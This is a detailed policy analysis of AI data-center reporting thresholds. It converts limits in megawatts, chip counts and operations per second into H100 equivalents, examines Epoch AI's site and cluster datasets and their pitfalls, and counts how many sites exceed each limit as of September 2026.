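The AI Data Center Moratorium Act's 20 MW limit corresponds to clearly less than 10^20 operations per second. If the limit refers to IT power, a site would reach it with about 9,100 B300s, 13,800 H100s or 37,700 TPUs of the type at Papillion. The B300s equal about 22,900 H100e, or 4.5 × 10^19 operations per second in FP8, and the TPUs about 8,500 H100e. If the limit refers to facility power, all these figures fall by a sixth to two-sevenths, so a site with B300s would reach it at 16,300 to 19,100 H100e.

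Even with the TPU v6e, the most efficient chip in the table, 20 MW of IT power supports only 28,100 H100e. Any site in the table that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s would therefore exceed 20 MW as well. That will stop being true when a chip delivers more than about 2,500 H100e per megawatt, 1.8 times the efficiency of Waltham Cross, because a site could then be above the computing limit and below the electrical one.

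At the other end of the range, the MIRI treaty's limit of 16 H100e is 3.2 × 10^16 operations per second in FP8, about 1/3,200 of the 10^20 limit. That capacity needs about 23 kW of IT power with H100s, 14 kW with B300s or 38 kW with Papillion's TPUs. The treaty covers only sets of chips above 16 H100e, so it would apply to an owner with at least 17 H100s, 7 B300s or 72 of those TPUs. A full rack of Nvidia's GB200 system has about 182 H100e, more than 11 times the treaty's limit.

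The lowest megawatt limits are far above the MIRI treaty's limit. California's 500 kW would power about 340 H100e using H100s or 570 H100e using B300s, which is 21 to 36 times the treaty's limit. No plausible megawatt limit could replace the treaty's, which is equivalent to 23 kW, because a utility could not distinguish that load from an ordinary small business's.

The table shows how much computing capacity a site full of one type of chip would have at each of the other limits. It treats every megawatt limit as IT power. If a bill means facility power, the capacity shown for its limit should be divided by 1.2 to 1.4.

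| Limit | H100e with H100s | H100e with B300s | H100e with Papillion's TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kW (California AB 1577) | 340 | 570 | 210 |
| 1 MW (EIA survey) | 690 | 1,140 | 420 |
| 20 MW (AI Data Center Moratorium Act) | 13,800 | 22,900 | 8,500 |
| 25 MW (Warner bill) | 17,200 | 28,600 | 10,600 |
| 30 MW (Colorado SB 26-102) | 20,600 | 34,300 | 12,700 |
| 50 MW (Barragán–Beyer bill) | 34,400 | 57,200 | 21,200 |
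| 1,000 chips (draft export plan) | 1,000 | 2,500 | 230 |
| 100,000 chips (draft export plan) | 100,000 | 252,000 | 22,500 |
| 200,000 chips (draft export plan) | 200,000 | 505,000 | 45,000 |

Power is a rough measure of computing, but a limit set in megawatts is more consistent across chip types than a limit on the number of chips. In these columns, the choice of chip changes the H100e at a given power by a factor of 2.7 and the H100e for a given number of chips by a factor of 11. The factor is smaller for power because newer chips, which do much more computing, also draw more power.

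### Peak speed and delivered speed

All the conversions so far use peak speed, which chips rarely reach in practice. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that data-sheet speeds assume an ideal workload. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that slow memory can keep a chip below its advertised number of operations per second.

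Generating text is the clearest case of a chip doing far less arithmetic than it could. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory, but it does very little arithmetic with them. Compute Reference calculates that an H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters in FP16 takes about 42 milliseconds to read the 140 GB of parameters and about 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. With one user, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic is idle 99.7% of the time. Serving eight users together reduces the idle time, because the chip produces eight tokens each time it reads the parameters.

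The number of simultaneous users can affect a system's total output more than its hardware does. On November 23, 2026, the industry group MLCommons published test results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack system. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the system produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests at once and 804 with five, a 61-fold difference. At the higher load, each user gets about 32 tokens per second instead of 161 and usually waits longer for the first one.

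A limit on delivered speed would therefore be hard to enforce. A site could be above it when busy and below it at night, and an owner could avoid registering by leaving chips idle. Officials would also have to measure performance inside the building, whereas they can work out the peak from the type and number of chips. These are good reasons for the order and the rule to have used theoretical maximum speed. The same limit applied to speed in use would have covered fewer sites. Scher and colleagues assumed that training runs at half of peak FP8 speed. At that rate, a site would need about 101,000 H100s to deliver 10^20 operations per second, the same number as under the FP16 reading.

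### What the Inference Performance Index would change

A less excusable bias of peak speed is that it rates two chips with equal arithmetic speed the same even if one has much faster memory. On November 9, 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to address this for inference, which means running a finished model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP/s. The index's scores are in GB300 equivalents, according to Nexithon Technologies, so its unit is a much faster chip than the H100.

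The apparent growth of the world's capacity depends heavily on the measure used. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) used the index and data on chip sales to find that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The ratio of these figures implies that the average unit of 8-bit capacity became about 1.8 times as useful for agents within a year.

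Using the index would change how a registry ranks sites. Newer chips must score higher per H100e than older ones, or the two growth rates would not have diverged. Papillion and Gallatin tie in H100e, but Gallatin would probably score much higher on the index because its B300s are years newer than Papillion's TPUs. An index limit set between their scores would catch only Gallatin, while a limit set between their chip counts would catch only Papillion.

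A limit in index units would also go out of date faster. Suppose an official had set one limit in H100e and another on the index a year ago, and a certain site had just met both. If that site had grown in line with the world's total, it would now be at 2.6 times the H100e limit and 4.6 times the index limit. The index limit would also have caught more of the sites that started out smaller. But owners below the H100e limit could have almost doubled their capacity to run agents without registering, if they bought chips with better memory and no more arithmetic speed.

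Whether that matters depends on the registry's purpose. The order and the rule were about training, and Epoch AI chose FP8 for H100e with training in mind. Although training also needs fast memory and links, an index of inference speed is the wrong measure of who could train a powerful model. It is a better measure of who could run a very large number of AI agents at once. None of the limits in the last section is aimed at that. The moratorium bill comes closest with its clause on running models "at scale", and an index score could give that phrase a meaning a regulator could check.

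The index would be awkward to put into law. A chip's score depends on assumptions about the model and the number of users, and the MLCommons results show that those assumptions can change the output of the same hardware many times over. A private research group maintains the index and can revise it at any time, so a statute would have to refer to one dated version or have an agency publish its own. Peak FP8 speed is a cruder measure, but chipmakers publish it, and two officials using the same data sheet will get the same answer.

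A registry could avoid much of this problem by asking owners for the type and number of their chips and how they are connected, as the MIRI treaty would. Officials could then calculate H100e, FP16 speed or an index score from the same form, and could later change the limit without asking registered owners for new information. They couldn't calculate any of these from a site's peak electricity demand unless they also knew which chips were inside.

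## Choosing the data: what each public dataset can and cannot show

Counting the sites above a limit requires a list of sites and their sizes. For large limits, the best public list is Epoch AI's AI Data Centers database, which had 99 sites in late November 2026. It works well for sites with about 100 MW of IT power or more and has more gaps below that. Epoch AI's older GPU Clusters database includes much smaller systems, down to 1,000 H100e, but Epoch AI has retired it in favor of the newer one. No public list covers sites nearly as small as the MIRI treaty's limit of 16 H100e. For a limit that low, estimates of how many AI chips exist can give little more than an upper bound on the number of sites.

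| Dataset | What one entry describes | Smallest size included | Limits it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Centers | A site, with its capacity on several dates | About 100 MW of IT power when complete, less outside the US | 100 MW and above; 10^20 operations per second, especially in FP16 |
| GPU Clusters | A cluster at one point in time | 1,000 H100e for clusters built after 2024 | 1,000 to 50,000 H100e |
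| AI Chip Sales, AI Chip Owners | Chips sold or owned, by quarter | No sites | A ceiling for any limit |
| General lists | Data centers of every kind | Varies | Megawatt limits that ignore AI |

### How Epoch AI sizes a site

Epoch AI starts its search for data centers with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. For example, a New York Times report on Amazon data centers in Mississippi led its researchers to search satellite images of Madison County. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and confirmed that the buildings there were Amazon's by comparing them with the company's site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park, the researchers also came across nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites.

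An AI data center can look like a warehouse from above, so the researchers look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 are coarse but frequent enough to date the land clearing and roof construction. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel. Drone video and thermal images sometimes help show whether a data center is running.

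The cooling equipment matters most because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. The estimate of IT power then follows from a formula:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

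The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, and Epoch AI assumes that facility power at a Google site is 1.2 times IT power, so the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW.

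The method depends on recognizing the equipment. When the researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are a bigger problem for a count. One of them can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model can't estimate its power from above.

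Where a company has not disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from its data on which companies own which chips, assuming a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. It assigns Nvidia B200s to a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025, and a mix of two TPU generations to a Google building that opened in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* (2026) shows how much depends on this inference. The table lists what each building at the Ohio site added, calculated from the running totals.

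| Building | Operational by | IT power added (MW) | Capacity added (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 67 | 34,000 | 510 |
| 2 | September 2024 | 77 | 39,000 | 510 |
| 3 | June 2025 | 78 | 95,000 | 1,220 |
| 4 | October 2025 | 111 | 156,000 | 1,410 |

Buildings 2 and 3 have almost the same power, but Epoch AI gives Building 3 more than twice the computing capacity because it assumes newer TPUs. If a building like these stood alone, its estimated capacity would fall below the FP8 limit of 50,531 H100e or well above it, depending on the chip assumed, and satellite images could not show which chip was inside.

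Other evidence can narrow the range. Most data centers need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit gives the number and size of the generators. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, though at the largest sites backup increasingly covers much less. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW, but few sites have so many sources. The database marks each chip type and chip count as either a company disclosure or an estimate, so an estimator can tell the stronger entries from the weaker ones.

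### Which sites the database includes

Epoch AI gives priority to the sites with the most computing capacity. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the bar for inclusion at roughly 100 MW of IT power once a site is complete. The database suits a limit of 100 MW or more. It suits the 10^20 limit less well under the FP8 reading, because a 100 MW site that uses B300s has about 114,000 H100e, more than twice that limit. An American site that will never grow beyond 60 MW could be above 10^20 operations per second today and still be too small for Epoch AI to look for. Under the FP16 reading, a site needs 88 MW of B300s to reach the limit, which is close to Epoch AI's bar. The database is therefore a good basis for counting sites under the FP16 reading, but it gives only a minimum under the FP8 reading, for the Barragán–Beyer bill's 50 MW limit and for the lower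 megawatt limits.

The database includes some American sites well under the bar. SpaceXAI's cluster in Atlanta has 17 MW and 11,470 H100e, and a CoreWeave site in Dalton, Georgia, has 28 MW, according to Globaia's September 4 copy of the data. Their inclusion doesn't mean that Epoch AI has looked for every site of that size.

Epoch AI includes smaller sites outside the United States so that American sites dominate its list less. The list has a CoreWeave site in Norway (42 MW) and a site in Melbourne (41 MW), but might have left out the same buildings in Ohio. Comparisons of American and foreign sites below 100 MW are therefore uneven. Chinese sites are also hard to verify from public sources. Globaia's *The Build-out* points out that only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese.

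With some exceptions, the database also leaves out data centers that began operating before 2024. This should have little effect on the count at 10^20 operations per second, since the leading sites of mid-2024 had only about 100,000 H100e. It matters more at low limits, which a single room of chips installed in 2022 and still running could exceed.

Epoch AI includes planned sites only if construction has begun and it thinks completion is reasonably likely, so its projections rarely extend more than two or three years. The list also grows as Epoch AI's search methods improve. It had 75 sites on August 4, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026), and 86 in mid-September.

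### How to avoid counting the wrong rows

To count existing sites, an estimator needs one row per site for the date of the count. Epoch AI's *Records* describes three linked tables, which at the time had one row for each of 96 sites, 576 rows for the sites' condition on particular dates, and 248 rows for their chips. The number of sites in the database differs from the number that exist, and the total number of rows is further off.

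The data behind a chart that Epoch AI published on June 11, 2026 appear to list Google's Omaha site twice. Seven rows under the site's name, dated from November 2024 to July 2027, all exceed 50,531 H100e. Another seven rows have the same dates and capacities under the name "TEST for cooling quantities". Someone at Epoch AI seems to have copied the Omaha entry to test a calculation and left the copy in the published table. Counting rows above the FP8 limit would count this one site 14 times, and keeping one row per name would still count it twice.

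The same table mixes observed capacity with projections. It labels projected rows only for sites expected to set a record, and puts all other sites under "Other data centers" whether their dates are past or future. As of June 11, the table listed 56 sites, excluding the test entry, and 17 of them had no computing capacity in operation. Those 17 included Meta's Hyperion and at least five of OpenAI's Stargate sites. Individual site pages also show observed and projected figures side by side. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site 81,000 H100e now, which is below the FP16 limit, and 141,000 in early 2028, which is above it.

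Even the field for a site's current capacity can contain a projection, because it shows the most recent value as of the day someone looks. A forecast therefore becomes the current figure when its date arrives, unless the research group Epoch AI has changed it. In June, the table projected that the Lake Mariner site in New York would reach 270,000 H100e on October 31. Epoch AI's automatically generated changelog, *AI data centers updates* (2026), shows the site jumping from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e on that day. New evidence may have confirmed the jump, but the date alone would have caused one. The Melbourne site is a clearer case. A satellite image from May showed unfinished construction, Epoch AI guessed that the work would take three more months, and a row dated August 9 lists 46,488 H100e in operation. For any site near a limit, an estimator should read the written note beside the latest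 row to see whether anyone has observed the new capacity.

Copies of a dataset can add errors. Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data fills in the months between observations with a straight line. It therefore gives CoreWeave's Dalton site 23,028 H100e on January 1, 2026, although Epoch AI's own rows go directly from zero in August 2025 to 32,239 in February 2026. The dated observations in Globaia's copy are safe to use.

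The table of chips needs different handling because each row gives the total number of one type of chip at a site. A site's total is therefore the sum of the latest row for each type. Microsoft's SAT14 site in San Antonio has a 2024 row for 12,963 H100s and a 2026 row for 12,750 B300s. The site has both sets of chips, about 45,000 H100e in total, so using only the latest row would leave out the H100s. At Abilene, a later row for B300s replaces an earlier one, so adding the two would count some chips twice.

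Epoch AI also revises its figures for past dates. In June it estimated that Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. By September its estimate for the same day was 31,885 H100e, which moved the site from above both readings of the 10^20 limit to below both. Epoch AI raised its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 76,000 to 97,000 H100e on November 1, then cut it to 53,000 five days later, when it replaced most of the site's assumed Ascend 910C chips with a mix that included slower ones. The site's estimated power hardly changed. The estimate for the four buildings at New Albany rose from about 210,000 H100e in the June data to 324,000 in September. Anyone making a count should save the files that day and give the date with the result. Sites should be matched between versions by address, because names change too. Lake Mariner's entry began with "Fluidstack" in June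 and with "Anthropic" in October.

Even after this cleaning, the database lists sites, while President Biden's order and the Commerce Department's rule applied to clusters. The dated rows often allow a count by building, which is a rough substitute for a count by cluster. For example, New Albany's Building 4 would exceed the FP16 limit alone, so the site qualifies if that building is a single cluster, even if Google has not connected it to the others.

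### GPU Clusters for limits below 50,000 H100e

By contrast, the older database lists clusters, includes small ones, and covers systems from before 2024, but it relies on what owners and journalists have published. To build it, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025) ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", used an AI model to extract the names of systems from the articles, and looked up each system's chips, owner, location and opening date by hand. They added systems from Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, and from MLPerf, a set of industry speed tests. Neither would have been enough alone, because owners choose whether to submit their systems.

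The result was 501 systems for 2019 to early 2025 and another 225 from earlier years. To qualify, a system needed at least 1% of the performance of the largest one known when it opened. For systems built after 2024, Epoch AI's *Inclusion* replaces this rule with a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100e, which was 1% of the leading cluster at the end of 2024. The fixed minimum helps when counting at low thresholds, because under the 1% rule Colossus 2 would have raised the minimum to nearly 15,000 H100e by now.

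The database's minimum is 1,000 H100e, and a cluster of that size needs about 0.9 MW of IT power with B300s or 1.5 MW with H100s. The database is therefore the only one of Epoch AI's lists whose rules cover sites of about 1 MW, the threshold that the EIA's survey and similar proposals use. It also has the only named examples near the 1,000-chip tier of the withdrawn export plan. But its minimum is more than 60 times the MIRI treaty's limit.

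A count from Epoch AI's cluster database should start with the database's own filters. They cover whether a cluster is operating, how certain its existence is, whether it is really a single cluster, and whether there is more than a 20% chance that it duplicates another entry. A ready-made filter combines these, but Pilz and colleagues designed it for studying trends, so it keeps clusters that have since shut down, and a count of existing sites has to remove them. Expanded clusters can also be counted twice, because Epoch AI gives each major upgrade a new entry. In the documented version, 30 of 482 entries had a later phase already in operation. Where Epoch AI calculated the power figures, they include cooling and other overhead, so they are closer to facility power than to the IT power in the newer database.

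Epoch AI leaves out the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit. It did this to protect its sources, after reports that attention from American think tanks was making Chinese organizations less open. The rounding is harmless at a threshold of 1,000 H100e but causes undercounting at 10^20 operations per second, which is 50,531 H100e in FP8. Any Chinese cluster from 45,000 to just under 55,000 H100e is listed as 50,000, so the count misses those between 50,531 and 55,000. Without names, nobody outside Epoch AI can reliably check whether a Chinese cluster is also in the newer database, so adding the two lists together could count it twice.

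Some entries do little or no AI work. Frontier, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge, has 37,632 AI chips, equivalent to 7,283 H100s, and 40 MW of power. It would count under the MIRI treaty, which covers chips however they are used, but a registry of commercial AI sites might exclude it.

The database's main weakness is its age. Pilz and colleagues ended their systematic search in February 2025, and Epoch AI last updated the database in March 2026. The thousands of chips that mid-sized cloud companies have bought since then are mostly missing. Epoch AI thinks the clusters in the database are broadly representative, which would make it possible to estimate roughly how many small clusters exist for each large one. This claim is less convincing for size than for country or sector, because a company is more likely to announce a cluster of 20,000 chips than one of 1,000. Google also rarely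 publicizes its TPU systems. Below 50,000 H100e, the database is best read as a list of known examples, and the true number of clusters is certainly higher.

### Chip totals as a ceiling

Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales data avoid the problem of hidden sites by counting chips as companies sell them. The January 2026 release was estimated from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The data cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei but leave out smaller makers such as Cerebras, Groq and Intel, whose chips Epoch AI believes would change the totals very little.

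These data don't say where any chip is, but they limit how many sites can exist above a given size. If all the chips in the world add up to T and the limit is L, there can be at most T ÷ L sites above it. Epoch AI's June estimate was 20.2 million H100e sold through 2025. With that total:

- at the FP8 reading of 10^20 (50,531 H100e), at most 399 sites;
- at the FP16 reading (about 101,000 H100e), at most 199 sites;
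- at the MIRI treaty's 16 H100e, at most about 1.26 million clusters.

The true numbers must be well below these, because the ceiling assumes that every site is exactly at the limit. Colossus 2 alone now has as much capacity as 29 sites at the FP8 limit. At 10^20, the ceiling still rules out a registry of thousands of sites. At 16 H100e, it is almost uninformative, because nobody knows how many of the chips are in small clusters.

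AI Chip Owners divides the total between companies for each quarter from 2022. Epoch AI used it to estimate that five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. These figures are enough to rule out some companies without searching for their sites, because a company that owns 30,000 H100e in total cannot fill a 50,531 H100e site with its own chips. That company might still operate a building full of other companies' chips, so this method works only for a registry of chip owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a third dataset, which estimates the capacity that five leading AI developers use, whoever owns it.

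Agreement between the owners data and the site data is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI estimated SpaceXAI's chip holdings, and some of Amazon's, from its own study of their data centers. It avoids using those estimates to infer the chips at a site, but comparing the two datasets for SpaceXAI still largely means checking Epoch AI's estimate against itself.

### Lists of every kind of data center

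The Warner bill, the EIA's survey and California's AB 1577 would cover data centers whether or not they run AI, so none of Epoch AI's lists can give a full count for them. The best-documented official list in the United States would be the EIA's, if the survey goes ahead, because it has a clear size limit and rule for combining buildings. Until the EIA collects data, its forecast of 1,400 filings is the nearest thing to an official count of American data centers above 1 MW. The Congressional Research Service's figure of more than 5,000 data centers has no size limit. Small server rooms probably account for most of the gap between the two figures, but some of it may come from the EIA's plan to treat neighboring buildings as one.

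Permits and environmental records cover many sites that never make the news. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* describes a tracker that draws on the US Environmental Protection Agency's register of facilities, California permits and Wikidata, and links each entry to its source. The tracker is useful for finding addresses and owners. The environmental register supplies identifiers and a compliance history, but the tracker takes its capacity estimates from Epoch AI, so it can't serve as an independent check on a count of data centers above 25 MW.

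Official Chinese totals count data centers by category but don't give their names or sizes. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that in 2023 China had 633 large and hyperscale data centers, 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing centers", the government's term for those built for AI. The three Chinese sites in the list of 86 therefore cannot be all of China's AI data centers, but the totals don't show how many exceed any particular threshold.

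Commercial databases may well be better than the public ones, but most of their contents are not public. The research firm Uptime Intelligence tracks proposed data centers above 100 MW, and its *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that North America had 64% of the power proposed in the first half of 2026. Many of the proposed sites have no building yet, so the figure belongs in a forecast of a registry's future size.

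SemiAnalysis, another research firm, sells a model of existing data centers. Its published rankings show that the count also depends on how buildings are grouped into sites. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis groups Google's buildings around Omaha with those in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and its buildings in Columbus with those in New Albany, Ohio. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Ohio group has more than 1 GW of capacity, about half of it for AI. Epoch AI lists all four places separately, and each had more than 101,000 H100e in its June data. At the FP16 limit, the same buildings therefore count as four qualifying sites under Epoch AI's definition and two under SemiAnalysis's.

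## Counting sites above computing-capacity thresholds

On September 4, 2026, at least 61 sites, 55 of them in the United States, had more than 10^20 operations per second of computing capacity in FP8, the likelier reading of President Biden's order. In FP16, the count drops to 46, with 42 in the United States. These counts and all those below are tallies from Epoch AI's site data. No published count at these limits appears to exist, so the tallies can be checked only against the site entries.

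### How the tally works

The newest full set of entries is Globaia's copy of the database as it stood on September 4, which has 86 sites. Each site has a series of dated capacity figures, and the tally uses the last one dated September 4 or earlier. Stargate Abilene, for example, had 127,337 H100e in September 2025, 254,674 in December and 509,348 from May 23, 2026. Its next figure, 1,018,696 H100e on November 1, was still a forecast in September, so the tally counts Abilene at 509,348.

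A site's latest capacity figure is not always its highest. Colossus 1, in Memphis, fell from 275,796 H100e in July 2025 to 209,125 in September, while SpaceXAI was replacing the site's cooling equipment, and was back at 275,796 in November. A count for October 2025 has to use the lower figure. Colossus 1 also has an entry from March 2025 that gives its power but leaves its computing capacity blank. Treating the blank as zero would drop a site with 200,000 H100e from the count, so the tally uses the previous figure.

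The count excludes 17 of the 86 sites because they had no AI chips running on September 4. Forecast dates for such sites often slip. In June, Epoch AI expected Goodnight, a campus in Texas, to have 120,000 H100e on June 15, but by September it had moved the date to December 15. Over the same period, it moved the date for Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, to reach 510,000 H100e from September 2026 to March 2028.

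The other 69 sites have a combined 13.9 million H100e, which matches Globaia's total for the month. The data no longer include the duplicate of Google's Omaha site that would have inflated a count in June.

### Sites above 10^20 and 10^21 operations per second

The table also includes a limit of 10^21, ten times the order's limit, to show how many sites far exceed the original. The FP16 rows assume that every chip runs half as fast in FP16 as in FP8.

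| Limit (operations per second) | Equivalent in H100e | Sites | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 in FP8 | 50,531 | 61 | 55 | 6 |
| 10^20 in FP16 | 101,061 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| 10^21 in FP8 | 505,306 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 10^21 in FP16 | 1,010,611 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether 15 sites would have to register depends on the number format used to measure their capacity. Three of them are less than 2% below the FP16 limit: Meta's sites in Gallatin, Tennessee, and Los Lunas, New Mexico, with 99,545 H100e each, and Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with 100,556. A law that set the limit at 100,000 H100s instead of 10^20 operations per second in FP16 would add Papillion but not the other two.

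The six foreign sites above the FP8 limit are CoreWeave's in Norway, Google's at Waltham Cross in England, Oracle's at Batam in Indonesia, DayOne's at Nusajaya in Malaysia, and Huawei's at Horinger and VNET's at Ulanqab, both in China. The Commerce Department's rule would have applied to American companies' foreign branches, so it could have covered the CoreWeave, Google and Oracle sites as well as the 55 in the United States. The count for China is low mostly because Chinese sites are hard to verify.

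The 55 American sites are in 27 states. Virginia and Texas have seven each, Ohio has five and Nebraska four. Texas had 15 sites in the database by late November, according to Epoch AI, but several were unfinished or below the limit in September. None of the 55 is in California or Colorado, two of the states whose legislators have proposed data center reporting. A state registry with a limit of 10^20 would have started empty in both, unless a site there is missing from the database.

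The count is least certain for the newest sites. Ten of the 61 are counted as passing the FP8 limit between June 11 and September 4, but satellite images confirmed operation at only one, Google's site in Arcola, Virginia. The opening dates of the other nine are inferred from earlier images or the developer's schedule. For example, Meta's site in Sarpy County, Nebraska, looked nearly finished in a May 4 image, and the researchers assumed it would open within three months. If none of the nine had opened by September 4, the count on that date would be 52.

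The count of seven sites at 10^21 is also uncertain. Two of them, Google's sites in Pryor, Oklahoma, and New Albany, Ohio, passed the limit only when a new building opened at each, on an estimated date in August. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the Pryor building had been running since May 17. By September, it had moved the opening to August 24 and raised the site total from 310,000 to 636,685 H100e. A third site, Abilene, is above the limit by less than 1%.

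By late November the five largest sites were all above 10^21 in FP8, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were also above it in FP16, Abilene again by less than 1%. Pryor and New Albany probably still exceed 10^21 in FP8, which would make at least seven sites. DayOne's Nusajaya campus would be an eighth, and the first outside the United States, if it opened four more buildings in October as forecast. The June table forecast that the data center company QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 990,000 H100e on November 15, making it the third-largest site in the world. That forecast clearly failed, since the campus isn't among the five largest.

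### How the count changes with the limit

The next table uses the same 69 sites. The last column shows what share of their combined 13.9 million H100e is at sites above each limit. It does not include capacity at sites the database has missed.

| Limit (H100e) | Sites | United States | Elsewhere | Share of listed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 | 60 | 9 | 100% |
| 25,000 | 68 | 59 | 9 | 99.9% |
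| 50,000 | 61 | 55 | 6 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 47 | 43 | 4 | 90% |
| 200,000 | 22 | 21 | 1 | 63% |
| 400,000 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 39% |
| 500,000 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35% |
| 800,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8% |

Each doubling of the limit removes a larger fraction of the remaining sites. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 H100e removes 10% of them, and going on to 100,000 removes 23%. The next three doublings remove 53%, 64% and 88%. A legislator would therefore get fairly similar lists at 50,000 and 100,000, but raising the limit from 100,000 to 200,000 would cut the list by more than half.

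The count is most sensitive to the limit just below 200,000 H100e. Seventeen sites, a quarter of the total, have between 171,000 and 216,000 H100e, partly because Meta has been building to a standard plan. Its sites in Cheyenne, Wyoming; Temple, Texas; Kuna, Idaho; and Montgomery, Alabama each have two buildings running, with about 152 MW of IT power and 173,000 to 175,000 H100e. Two other sites are almost the same size. Raising a limit from 172,000 to 176,000 H100e, a change of about 2%, would cut the count from 31 sites to 25. A limit of 140,000 would be much safer because no site has between 134,000 and 143,000 H100e, so a small error in the conversion would not change the count.

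A registry with a threshold of 50,000 H100e would include 61 sites. Raising the threshold to 100,000 would leave 47 sites with 90% of the listed capacity, and raising it to 200,000 would leave 22 sites with 63%. The 14 sites between 50,000 and 100,000 H100e hold only 8% of the capacity, so they add little to a registry meant to show where most of the computing is. They matter as much as the larger sites if the registry is meant to include every place that could repeat a large training run from a few years ago, because each could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at peak speed.

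Below about 50,000 H100e, the list gives only examples of sites and can't be used as a count. Smaller computing sites should outnumber larger ones, but the list has 25 sites between 100,000 and 200,000 H100e, 14 between 50,000 and 100,000, seven between 25,000 and 50,000, and one below 25,000, SpaceXAI's cluster in Atlanta. The numbers drop because Epoch AI's method misses many small sites, which rarely appear in announcements and news stories.

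The eight sites below 50,000 H100e support this explanation. Vantage's site in San Antonio, Stream's near Phoenix and the Sines campus in Portugal are early phases of projects that should each pass 150,000 H100e. Alibaba's Zhangbei site uses enough electricity to meet the database's usual standard, although its chips are slow. The Melbourne site qualifies under the looser rule for foreign sites. Only the remaining three, in Atlanta, Dalton and San Antonio, are small American sites with no recorded plans to grow. The United States surely has more than three such sites. The older Epoch AI database of GPU clusters lists many more systems of this size, but its sources end in 2025.

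The 69 sites in the 10,000 row are all the sites in the database, so the same 69 would appear at 1,000 H100e or at the MIRI treaty's limit of 16. Even the count of 61 sites above 50,000 is probably a minimum, because the researchers don't look for every American site of that size.

### Campuses, sites and buildings

The count also depends on how a site is defined. QTS runs three groups of buildings within about a kilometer of each other in Sandston, Virginia. The database lists them separately as Richmond 1, 2 and 3, with 242,547, 182,921 and 174,836 H100e, and does not name the owner of the chips. Epoch AI's own definition, which joins nearby buildings that share a facility operator, seems to make them one site. That site would have 600,304 H100e and be the eighth above 10^21 in FP8.

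Lake Mariner, in New York State, was one site in the June data, but the September data split it by chip owner into two sites at the same street address. One, leased by the cloud company Core42, has 71,753 H100e, and the other, used by Anthropic, has 58,565. Each exceeds the FP8 limit but not the FP16 limit. Counted as one site, they would have 130,318 H100e and exceed both limits.

Merging the Richmond entries and the Lake Mariner entries would lower the count from 61 to 58 in FP8 and from 46 to 45 in FP16, and raise it from seven to eight at 10^21. A broad definition of a site shortens the list at a low threshold by combining several filings into one, but it can lengthen the list at a high threshold because buildings too small to qualify alone may qualify together. Drafters who worry that owners will split a campus to stay under the threshold should choose the broad definition.

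Counting by building, as a stand-in for counting by cluster, lowers the total. Of the 61 sites above the FP8 limit, 48 appear to have at least one building above it. The other 13 exceed it only when the capacity of several buildings is combined. This tally divides capacity equally among buildings that opened together.

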